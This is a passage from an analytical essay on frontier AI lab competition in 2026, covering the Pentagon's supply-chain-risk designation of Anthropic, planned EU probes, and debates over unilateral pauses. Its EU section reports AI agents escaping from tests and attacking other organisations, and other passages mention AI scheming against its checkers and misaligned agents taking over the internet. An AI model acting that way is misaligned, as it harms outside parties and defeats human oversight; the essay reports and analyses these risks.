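The safety scores mostly reflect policies, published tests and company structure, and don't certify how safely a model behaves in use (eWEEK, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes a newer tracker that looks at behaviour directly. It found large differences in how leading models act as autonomous agents, with the worst results for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That supports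 the idea that it matters whose model is in front, but a test of a finished model can't show what its maker would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

The best evidence of how a lab behaves under pressure would be a promise it had kept at great sacrifice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. The labs with the best grades therefore look most alike on commitments to pause, where a difference between them would matter most.

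The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its executives' power to overrule the company's safety advisers. While they have that power, OpenAI's response to an emergency could depend on how seriously a few people take the danger. The same may be true of Google.

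## Government action that falls on one lab: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Product releases determined which lab led in autumn 2026. Earlier that year, the US government had tried to cut Anthropic, a leading lab, off from much of its business after it refused to lift two limits on how the military could use its models.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military users do things it forbade other customers, including offensive cyber operations. But its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could pick a target and fire without a person deciding.

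In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Amodei's reasons. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. If he is right about the law, a promise to stay within it protects Americans less than it seems to. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

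The dispute tested whether Anthropic would refuse a powerful customer. A lab may one day have to do that to keep a dangerous system under control, though neither limit is mainly about extinction.

The Pentagon wouldn't accept any exceptions. On January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline.

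### What a supply-chain-risk designation does

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the defence secretary keep a company's products out of sensitive government computer systems. The usual worry is sabotage, such as a foreign supplier hiding a back door in its equipment. The designation allows the defence department to refuse to buy from the company and to stop contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department. It doesn't stop them from using the products elsewhere.

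Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code covers national security systems and refers to the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers instead to "any person" and adds the phrase "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
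|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces the designation |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal determination under both laws |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| March 26 | The California court blocks Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the Section 3252 designation |
| April 8 | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
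| August 27 | The California court rules that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the designation under the 2018 law, 2-1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The full court had not decided by November 20. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. It has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

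### Why the courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years, during which it praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no way to watch or switch off a model once the military was running it. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, but said it couldn't trust the company. In its main memo, it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the day after Hegseth signed the determination, the official who wrote that memo emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it.

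The appeals court saw the conflict as a contract dispute. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who argued that the Pentagon had hired Anthropic even though Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and that Hegseth acted only when the company turned down the clause.

Katsas also read the 2018 law broadly. Anthropic argued that the law covers only people with bad intentions. He replied that it concerns what a supplier does, regardless of motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by the technology trade group CCIA. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson objected that this reading makes any contractor a supply-chain risk if it is willing to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

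If Lin is right, Anthropic could perhaps have avoided the designation by keeping its objections private, but not if Katsas is right that the Pentagon was reacting to the limits themselves. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas looks beyond the contract and also counts the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the risk, noting that they had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin looked at one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so if the ruling stands, the Pentagon could treat any lab's safety training as a supply-chain risk when it interferes with government use.

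The government has a serious argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive as they can a president, so people who worry about one person controlling AI, as OpenAI's founders did, have reason to dislike a private veto over the military. That is a reason to buy from someone else, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it doesn't justify punishing Anthropic's other customers.

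### Who took over the work

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). In September officials expected to finish moving classified work off Claude by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5, about seven months after Hegseth's announcement. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (아이뉴스24, 2026), a Korean summary of a BBC report, attributes a delay of roughly two months to the number of systems Claude was built into. One was Maven, the data platform that Palantir runs for the military. Meanwhile the Pentagon expanded its work with all three rivals, and use of OpenAI's tools grew.

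The new suppliers probably accepted weaker limits. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and he told Amodei that the other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. This is good evidence of what the Pentagon demanded, but only indirect evidence of what each company signed. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, reportedly with an agreed "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he had just lost the work to OpenAI, so his opinion is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI's or Google's models might also still refuse some orders that their contracts allow.

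OpenAI and Google took the work as Anthropic's replacements, but some of their employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

This is a small, real example of replacement, and it didn't work like the changes of leader in the autumn. When a lab loses first place to a better model, its successor can be careful or careless. When a government removes a lab for setting limits, it looks for a successor that sets fewer. The Future of Life Institute's grades give a rough idea of the difference. If the three companies shared the military work equally, which is only an assumption, the average supplier would score

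$$\frac{0.38 + 0.65 + 2.01}{3} \approx 1.01$$

points below Anthropic. The invented chances used earlier for an ordinary change of leader gave a fall of 0.59. xAI makes most of the difference. It seemed an unlikely overall leader, but the Pentagon was willing to consider it for classified work within months.

### Why Anthropic stayed in front

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. Investors and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

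Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, but the effect isn't obvious from its sales or its models. Its annualized revenue reached $81 billion by the end of October, and in November it sold shares to the public and set a capability record. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.1% of revenue at the October rate. Even a loss of $5 billion, one reading of "several billion", would have been about 6%.

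One reason is that the designation affected sales to particular customers. It didn't take away the chips, researchers or investors that Anthropic needed to build the next model. A smaller lab that depended on government contracts could have lost its place.

The courts also stopped the most damaging measure early. On February 27 Hegseth had declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it had nothing to do with defence. Lin blocked this 27 days later. When the government argued that Anthropic was doing well, she answered that her injunction was the reason. So Anthropic's success shows that a leading lab can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but it is little evidence that one could survive the boycott Hegseth announced.

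Anthropic's lead probably helped too. In April, while the designation under the 2018 law was in force, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. The National Security Agency and NASA also started using the model, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. A government finds it harder to shun a company whose product it can't get elsewhere. This supports the argument that a lab concerned about existential risk should stay in front, since an equally principled lab in fourth place would have had much less bargaining power.

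### What a harsher measure could do

A boycott like the one Hegseth announced could cause a lab to lose its lead. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power, and both also sell cloud services to the military. If they had to choose between the two customers, Anthropic could lose the chips it trains on. With leads as short as they were in the autumn, a few months without enough chips would probably put another lab ahead. At a July hearing, the government's lawyer said the boycott was no longer part of the case, according to Lawfare. Lin later ruled that Hegseth never had the authority to order it. But the government would not agree to an order barring it from trying again.

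Some of the same pressure can come without a boycott. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The law doesn't require that, but a contractor that uses Claude for only some projects has to prove that it kept them separate from the rest, and it may decide that switching is simpler.

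At the February meeting, Hegseth also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' output for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two limits. This would have kept Anthropic in the lead but overruled its judgement. Counting only changes of leader would miss this, even though in the invented example at the start, a rise of two percentage points in the concerned leader's own risk was as bad as losing first place to the runner-up.

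The dispute may also affect labs that the government has not acted against. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That is one side's description, but rival labs can see what happened. The race to the top relies partly on customers rewarding a careful leader, but here a very powerful customer punished the leader and gave its work to companies that raised fewer objections. A lab considering a similar limit now has to allow for the possibility of the same treatment.

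### Europe's planned investigations

A regulator that wants more safety can also put the most pressure on labs that are open about their problems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had disclosed over the summer that their AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. In October the Commission asked them for more information, including whether the agents had hit anyone in the EU. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission says it is still assessing the companies' replies.

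Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For Anthropic, that would be about $2.4 billion at its October sales rate, which would be painful but wouldn't end its lead. The Commission may not be able to fine either company, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

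The Commission has good reason to investigate, since a safety regulator should worry about agents that break into other companies' systems. But it learned of the incidents from the companies responsible, so a lab that didn't notice its agents escaping, or noticed and kept quiet, would not have received a letter. The example below uses invented numbers to compare a careful lab with a careless one.

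| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious incident in a year | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that the lab notices it | 90% | 40% |
| Chance that it reports what it notices, if reporting is voluntary | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of an investigation, voluntary reporting | 9% | 6% |
| Chance of an investigation, compulsory reporting | 9% | 12% |

With voluntary reporting, the careless lab has three times as many incidents but is less likely to face an investigation, and it learns that it benefits from staying silent. In practice, other things matter besides openness, because Google also disclosed hacks by its models, but the reported plans concern only OpenAI and Anthropic.

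The natural remedy is to require every lab to report incidents, as Amodei's proposed federal law would. In the example, if both labs obeyed, the careless lab would again face the greater risk of investigation, at 12% against the careful lab's 9%. That gap is still much smaller than the difference in their conduct, because the careless lab can't report incidents it never noticed. If it noticed only a quarter of them, its risk would fall to 7.5%, and the careful lab would again be more likely to be investigated.

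A reporting duty therefore removes the bias only if labs must also look for incidents. A regulator could set minimum standards for monitoring or send in outside evaluators. It could also reduce fines for companies that report promptly, as competition authorities do for cartel members who confess, and punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

The AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. But if its research exemption covers escapes during internal tests, a lab could choose not to report the next one without breaking that rule.

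## If a concerned lab stops alone: the dispute over "Against SURA"

A concerned lab could also give up first place by choice. Some people who think AI might kill everyone want any lab that agrees with them to stop building it now, whatever its rivals do. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against this in his essay "Against SURA". SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

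Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA, under which companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Under SURA, worried employees should also resign, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, even if they think their company is better than its rivals. Worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI even if they expect others, such as China, to carry on. Alexander objects that SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

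Other campaigners ask for less. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a July march from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's. The marchers wanted the head of every major lab to promise to pause if every other major lab credibly did the same, so no lab would have to stop alone. Alexander had already distinguished mutual from unilateral pauses in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which a supporter of a mutual pause grows exasperated with an opponent who keeps attacking a unilateral one.

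### Alexander's case for carrying on

Alexander divides the possible strategies into two groups. Plan A is to work for a global pause. Plan C covers everything else, and in practice it is the fallback if there is no pause. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises it in four steps:

1. The concerned companies race now, and widen their lead over the dismissive ones as much as they can.
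2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Alexander prefers Plan A, the global pause, but thinks it will probably fail. He also thinks that in many of the futures where humanity survives, it does so through Plan C. He therefore wants people to work for the pause while preparing for Plan C as a fallback.

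In his view, stopping now would ruin that fallback. Plan C depends on a lead, and on people inside the leading companies who will insist on using it for safety. A company that stops loses the lead, and employees who resign can't argue for a pause at the critical moment. Labs that dismiss the risk will ignore any call to stop, so only the companies and researchers Plan C relies on will heed it.

He also thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely. The July petition for an international slowdown is some evidence for this, because it drew attention as an appeal from people who worked at the leading companies.

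How much damage one lab would do by stopping depends on which labs remain in front. Plan C relies on the lead that the concerned labs as a group have over the dismissive ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that three concerned labs are six, five and four months ahead of the best dismissive lab. If the first one stops, the group's lead shrinks from six months to five. If all three stop, it disappears. Alexander's argument is therefore much stronger against a movement that persuades every concerned lab to stop than against Anthropic stopping alone, which would probably leave OpenAI or Google in front.

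The joint lead is useful only if the concerned labs pause together. Otherwise, each lab has only its own lead, and CA23 expects Anthropic's to be under a month.

### When stopping pays

A stop can fail, leaving a replacement in the lead, or it can start a general slowdown. Whether it is worth trying depends on how likely the slowdown is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the concerned lab keeps racing. If it stops and another lab replaces it, the risk is 25%. If its stop triggers a general slowdown, the risk is 5%. Let $q$ be the chance of triggering one. Stopping lowers the risk when

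$$5q + 25(1-q) < 20, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{25-20}{25-5} = 25\%.$$

The numerator is what the world loses if the stop fails, and the denominator is the whole difference between a failed stop and a successful one. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Risk if the lab races | Risk if the stop fails | Risk after a general slowdown | Chance of a slowdown needed |
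|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| Much worse replacement | 20% | 35% | 5% | 50% |
| Slowdown too short to help much | 20% | 25% | 12% | 38% |
| Replacement only half as much worse | 20% | 22.5% | 5% | 14% |
| Pause that the lab can reverse | 20% | 21% | 5% | 6% |

The last column must include only the chance that the stop itself adds, not the chance that Congress would have slowed everyone down anyway.

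The table is also based on the assumption that a failed stop raises the risk, which not everyone accepts. In Gan's race model, one lab's near-stop lowers the risk even without an agreement, although the model leaves out Alexander's main worry, that a more reckless lab would take its place. And if Zarkesh is right that Anthropic's presence speeds up its rivals, a failed stop might leave the risk at or below 20%. Stopping would then be worthwhile however small the chance that others follow.

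### A pause with a way back

The last row of the table is close to what Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has in mind. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea and says Alexander admits this deep into his essay.

In Irving's version, a leading lab announces that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. It then offers to work with other companies and countries to adapt and strengthen that definition. Capability researchers move to alignment or product work instead of losing their jobs. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the lab resumes training.

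This answers much of Alexander's objection. The concerned staff stay at the lab, its products still earn money, and it can rejoin the race if the attempt fails. In the example, a failed attempt costs one percentage point instead of five, so the threshold falls to

$$\frac{21-20}{21-5} = 6.25\%.$$

A lab that stops alone may lose more than one point. First place changed so quickly in autumn 2026 that a lab that waited three months for an answer might fall to third, though Google's return to first place suggests that it could recover.

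Rivals would also know that the lab meant to resume, and could wait. A permanent stop is a stronger sign that the lab believes its own warnings, so it might persuade more people. Suppose a permanent stop has a 40% chance of starting a general slowdown. It would then lower the expected risk from 20% to 17%. A reversible pause would need only a 25% chance of starting one to achieve the same reduction. In this example, Irving's reversible pause is therefore better unless the option to resume lowers the chance of a slowdown by more than 15 percentage points.

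Irving also disputes the idea that a company willing to stop alone would be even more willing to promise to stop if others do. The promise requires nothing of the company until the others act, but it commits the company to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing. Irving argues that companies don't usually act on such evidence, and that a decision to stop today doesn't require it.

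That is a fair point about how companies work, but his own plan requires the same judgement later. Before it resumes, the lab has to decide whether anyone has followed. OpenAI slowed some of its training in autumn 2026 because of its own security problems. If Anthropic had been waiting for other labs to follow it then, it would have been hard to say whether this slowdown counted. Anthropic's six-week training delay avoided the problem because it had a planned length and didn't depend on what anyone else did.

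People also disagree about whether AI development could restart after a long stop. Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, thinks there is little risk that a stop would last extremely long. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) compares those who fear this to someone on fire who won't let anybody put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as people expect, nobody will forget about it.

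wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives an economic argument for the opposite view. AI progress depends on better chips and on growing investment, and the investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. Once investors lose confidence, they may not come back for a long time, so a pause probably means an "AI winter".

Both are writing about AI as a whole, but wolajacy's argument is stronger for a single company. Humanity can return to a useful technology after a ten-year pause, while a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments may not survive one bad year. A lab that wants to be able to resume therefore needs to keep its pause short or arrange in advance for its suppliers and investors to wait.

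### What one more departure does

Mowshowitz accepts what he considers Alexander's best point, that Plan A may well fail and that many good outcomes go through Plan C. He disputes what effect one more person resigning or a few more people calling for a stop would have.

He agrees that Plan C would suffer if every worried person left every lab, but nobody expects that to happen. He thinks moderate versions of SURA could help or hurt, and on balance he expects them to help even Plan C, which could happen if public alarm made it harder for companies to skip the pause in step two. He also thinks the world should prepare for both plans, but that a particular person or group can reasonably work on only one.

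OpenAI's history is a reason to be careful with this argument. Each safety researcher who left in 2024 may have been right that one departure changed little, but together the departures probably made the company less careful. Someone who judges a choice by the difference it makes on its own has to consider how many colleagues are reasoning the same way.

It also matters which job the person leaves. A capability researcher who quits the industry slows the company a little and barely affects its safety work, while an alignment researcher who quits mostly weakens the safety work. Under SURA, as Alexander defines it, both should quit, but it is much easier to argue that the capability researcher should.

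### Whether it is too early

Decker sides with Alexander, mainly because he thinks the danger is still some way off. For at least the next three years, he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. He argues that an AI that wiped out humanity couldn't survive afterwards, because there are far too few robots to keep things running without people. Training new models also takes so much computing power that he doesn't expect a sudden leap in ability. In 2019, OpenAI declined to release GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Decker thinks that decision now looks silly, and he expects people to feel the same about a pause over today's models.

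If Decker is right about the danger, a lab that pauses now uses up its lead before it needs it. But a lab can't save its lead for later. First place changes so often that a two-month pause today may have almost no effect on who leads in three years. An early pause would do more lasting damage if leads tended to grow, for example because the best model is also the best at building its successor. Decker can't easily rely on that argument, because he doubts that AI will improve itself so quickly.

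Some opponents of an early stop also argue that companies, investors and governments may have limited willingness to accept pauses, and that an unnecessary pause would make the next one harder to get. On this argument, the best time to stop would be just before AI becomes dangerous. But nobody knows how to recognise that moment, and a lab that waits for it may wait too long.

Decker also worries about trust, because companies will listen to a warning only if they believe the person giving it would be glad to see AI go well. If campaigners say no decent person can work at a lab, he expects companies to treat every warning as a ploy, like a request for a ceasefire from an army at a disadvantage.

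His last argument is that nobody will ever know for certain that they have solved alignment, because any AI used to check another AI might itself be scheming. He concludes that people who ask for a pause until researchers solve alignment are asking for a permanent stop.

This works against a pause with no other way to end, but Irving's ends when it becomes clear that nobody is following. It also causes trouble for Plan C. In the final step, the concerned labs release their AI because rivals are about to catch up, whether or not anyone knows that it is safe. If certainty is impossible, Plan C replaces it with a deadline set by the least careful competitor. (Decker's post had a sponsor, the AI company Mechanize, though he promises that his views are independent of it.)

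### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, is the best recent evidence on whether leaving a lab changes minds. Coxon had spent three years doing pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He left the industry and explained why in seven posts on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

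In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon had worked among people who accepted this reasoning, which is much the same as Plan C's. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

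Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), written five days after the resignation, reported 169 million views, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. That implies about six million views for Leike, although he had co-led the Superalignment team and Coxon was little known.

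The difference must have been mostly timing. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September 2026, OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs and the attack on Hugging Face had dried the ground. If he is right, people who resign can't count on the same effect, because it depends on what else has just happened.

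The resignation's effect on public opinion is less clear. A YouGov survey from October 2025, cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), found that 53% of American adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. About a week after Coxon's posts, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a higher figure. By the end of September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the polls' wording differed, and people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. The Hugging Face attack also happened between the first poll and the other two, so the whole rise can't be attributed to Coxon's resignation.

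YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a cleaner comparison over a longer period. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. In a poll taken two weeks after the resignation, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). A general slowdown in the near future would need the support of a Republican president, and concern has risen mostly among people with less influence over him.

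The public also wants something milder than SURA. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and 86% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and within days published his first essay on pacing.

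Both sides can use Hubinger's reply. News organisations around the world reported it because he was still in charge of the work, which supports Alexander's view that worried people should stay. But he might not have written anything that week if he hadn't been answering a resignation. Mowshowitz thinks that quitting a major lab and raising the alarm obviously works.

The resignation's effect on policy is less certain. Amodei's essay and the White House Accord came within a month of it, but Amodei gave other reasons for writing, and employees had already petitioned for a slowdown in July. By early December the labs still had no common limit on their pace. Coxon's case is good evidence that a leading lab would get enormous attention if it stopped, since a company stopping is bigger news than one researcher resigning. It is much weaker evidence that rivals would follow, and the break-even calculation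 depends on the probability that they would.

### A rule that every side could claim

Buterin's objection doesn't depend on that chance. He takes his standard from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, which he says shaped his philosophy. In one of them, Alexander distinguished asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones, which work equally well for anybody. He classed violence as symmetric and logical debate as asymmetric, because debate done properly can only prove true things.

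Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test because building the most powerful AI first works for whoever has the chips and the talent, whether or not they deserve to win. He also applies a version of the Golden Rule, which tells people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If everyone followed Plan C, every lab that believes itself the most responsible would race to stay ahead.

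The history of the two leading labs supports Buterin's argument. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each distrusted the leader of their day, and both could have defended themselves with Plan C. A Chinese lab could make the same argument about all of them, and Buterin has some sympathy for Chinese labs that publish their models. He blames the change on the AI scene around San Francisco, which he thinks has moved from wanting a large coalition to trusting a small one. He says he has only medium confidence in any of this.

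The break-even example can account for part of this objection. A lab that knows its rivals also think they are the safest should be less sure that it is the safest. If it sees a 50% chance that its replacement would be just as safe, the expected risk after a failed stop falls from 25% to 22.5%, and the threshold falls from 25% to 14%. The rest of Buterin's argument is moral and would apply even if the lab could prove that it was the safest.

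Alexander's answer, which Pace quotes at length, is that he favours win-win bargaining too, since both of his preferred options are agreed pauses. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree on one. But he never suggested that when bargaining fails, people should press the side they prefer to surrender. He gives four comparisons:

- He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out halfway through a race.
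- He hates war, but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.
- He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons together, but doesn't think one should disarm while its enemies stay armed.
- He wishes nobody used Twitter, but stays on it so that bad people don't dominate the public square.

Pace thinks these comparisons leave out what is wrong with joining the race. In one of his own, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and some citizens raise a militia to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another, an AI safety company switches to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of the company already building one.

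Pace has found a real weakness in Alexander's comparisons. A lab that builds a dangerous AI creates the danger itself, however good its intentions, whereas a Democratic candidate who stays in the race doesn't risk destroying the country by campaigning. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, but a country can keep them for decades without using them, and the comparison would fit better if building each warhead risked detonating it.

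But Pace also assumes that his Mexican government can defeat both the cartels and the militia, so it doesn't need either. If it could stop only the militia, the choice would be much harder, because the cartels would win. A worried Anthropic employee is closer to that position, since resigning may weaken Anthropic but doesn't stop Meta or xAI. Pace's argument is strongest when addressed to governments, which could stop every lab, and Alexander's when addressed to a person who can affect only one.

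### Which disagreements are about facts

Much of the dispute is about things that people could in principle find out:

| Question | Who disagrees | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Would other labs follow one that stopped? | Alexander and Irving | A real pause at a leading lab that is open to others |
| Does quitting a lab help or harm Plan C? | Alexander and Mowshowitz | How labs behave after resignations of capability and alignment staff |
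| How soon could AI kill everyone? | Decker and Hubinger's side | Tests of what new models can do |
| Could development restart after a long stop? | Grace and wolajacy | How investors respond to shorter delays |
| How hard is alignment? | Nearly everyone | Progress on more capable models, though perhaps too late |

Argument has narrowed these differences between some of the people involved. Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged and revised their statements for *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* in private, and report that each convinced the other on many points.

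Suppose everyone agreed that stopping would certainly raise the risk from 20% to 22%, with no chance of a slowdown. Any remaining disagreement would be ethical. If only the total risk matters, the lab should continue. Someone who still wants it to stop believes that helping to build something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, even when abstaining makes the catastrophe slightly more likely. Mowshowitz has some sympathy for this view. He doesn't generally judge actions by fixed duties, but says that building superintelligence under these conditions does seem rather evil by that standard.

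Buterin's rule is another ethical commitment, because it requires a lab to give up an advantage that it wouldn't want everyone to claim. A third is wolajacy's view that never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction, which means even a successful general slowdown could be a loss. Estimating how rivals would respond can't settle whether that view is right, because the answer depends on how much a possible future is worth compared with the lives of the people a failure would kill.

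## A slowdown by law: who would lead afterwards

A law can slow down labs that see no danger in AI, which a worried lab can't do by stopping on its own. Yet in 2023 some of the people most afraid of AI argued against many such laws, because a long delay could change which labs lead.

The argument starts from the view that the world has been lucky in which labs lead. Their leaders fear what they are building, and the labs are American or American-owned, so it is easier to put them under a common rule. Other companies could have got there first. A long delay would give those companies time to catch up, and the labs that led afterwards would in effect be a new random pick from all those that might plausibly lead. If today's leading labs are better than the average of that group, their replacements will probably be worse.

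The Future of Life Institute's summer grades give a rough idea of what could be lost if another company replaced Anthropic as leader. The five American candidates average about 1.78 points, against Anthropic's 2.66. Picking a leader at random from all five would lower the expected score by 0.88 points, almost a whole letter grade, while picking from the top three would lower it by only 0.34. A delay of a few months would probably leave the same three companies in front, but a delay of ten years could bring in companies that don't exist yet.

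People who accept the argument can still support some slowdowns. In 2023 it led to these judgements:

| Slowdown | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every dangerous project slows equally | Very good | Everyone gets more time and nobody gains on anybody |
| The leading labs slow together just before AI becomes dangerous | Very good | They use their lead when time is most valuable |
| The leading labs slow together years earlier | Bad | They use up their lead too soon |
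| A strong global treaty | Very good | It also stops careless labs, though its collapse could leave more labs at the front |
| Strong US regulation | Good | It covers every US lab, though foreign labs could eventually take over |
| An immediate US moratorium | Bad | Progress partly catches up after a short one, and a long one moves the lead abroad |

Extra time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers can then test models that are almost dangerous and governments can see what they are dealing with. So a slowdown can be a mistake one year and a good idea a few years later. If Amodei is right that misaligned agents could soon take over the internet, a joint slowdown is no longer too early, as it would have been in 2023. It may still be too early if Decker is right that the danger is years away.

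### How likely a change of leader has to be

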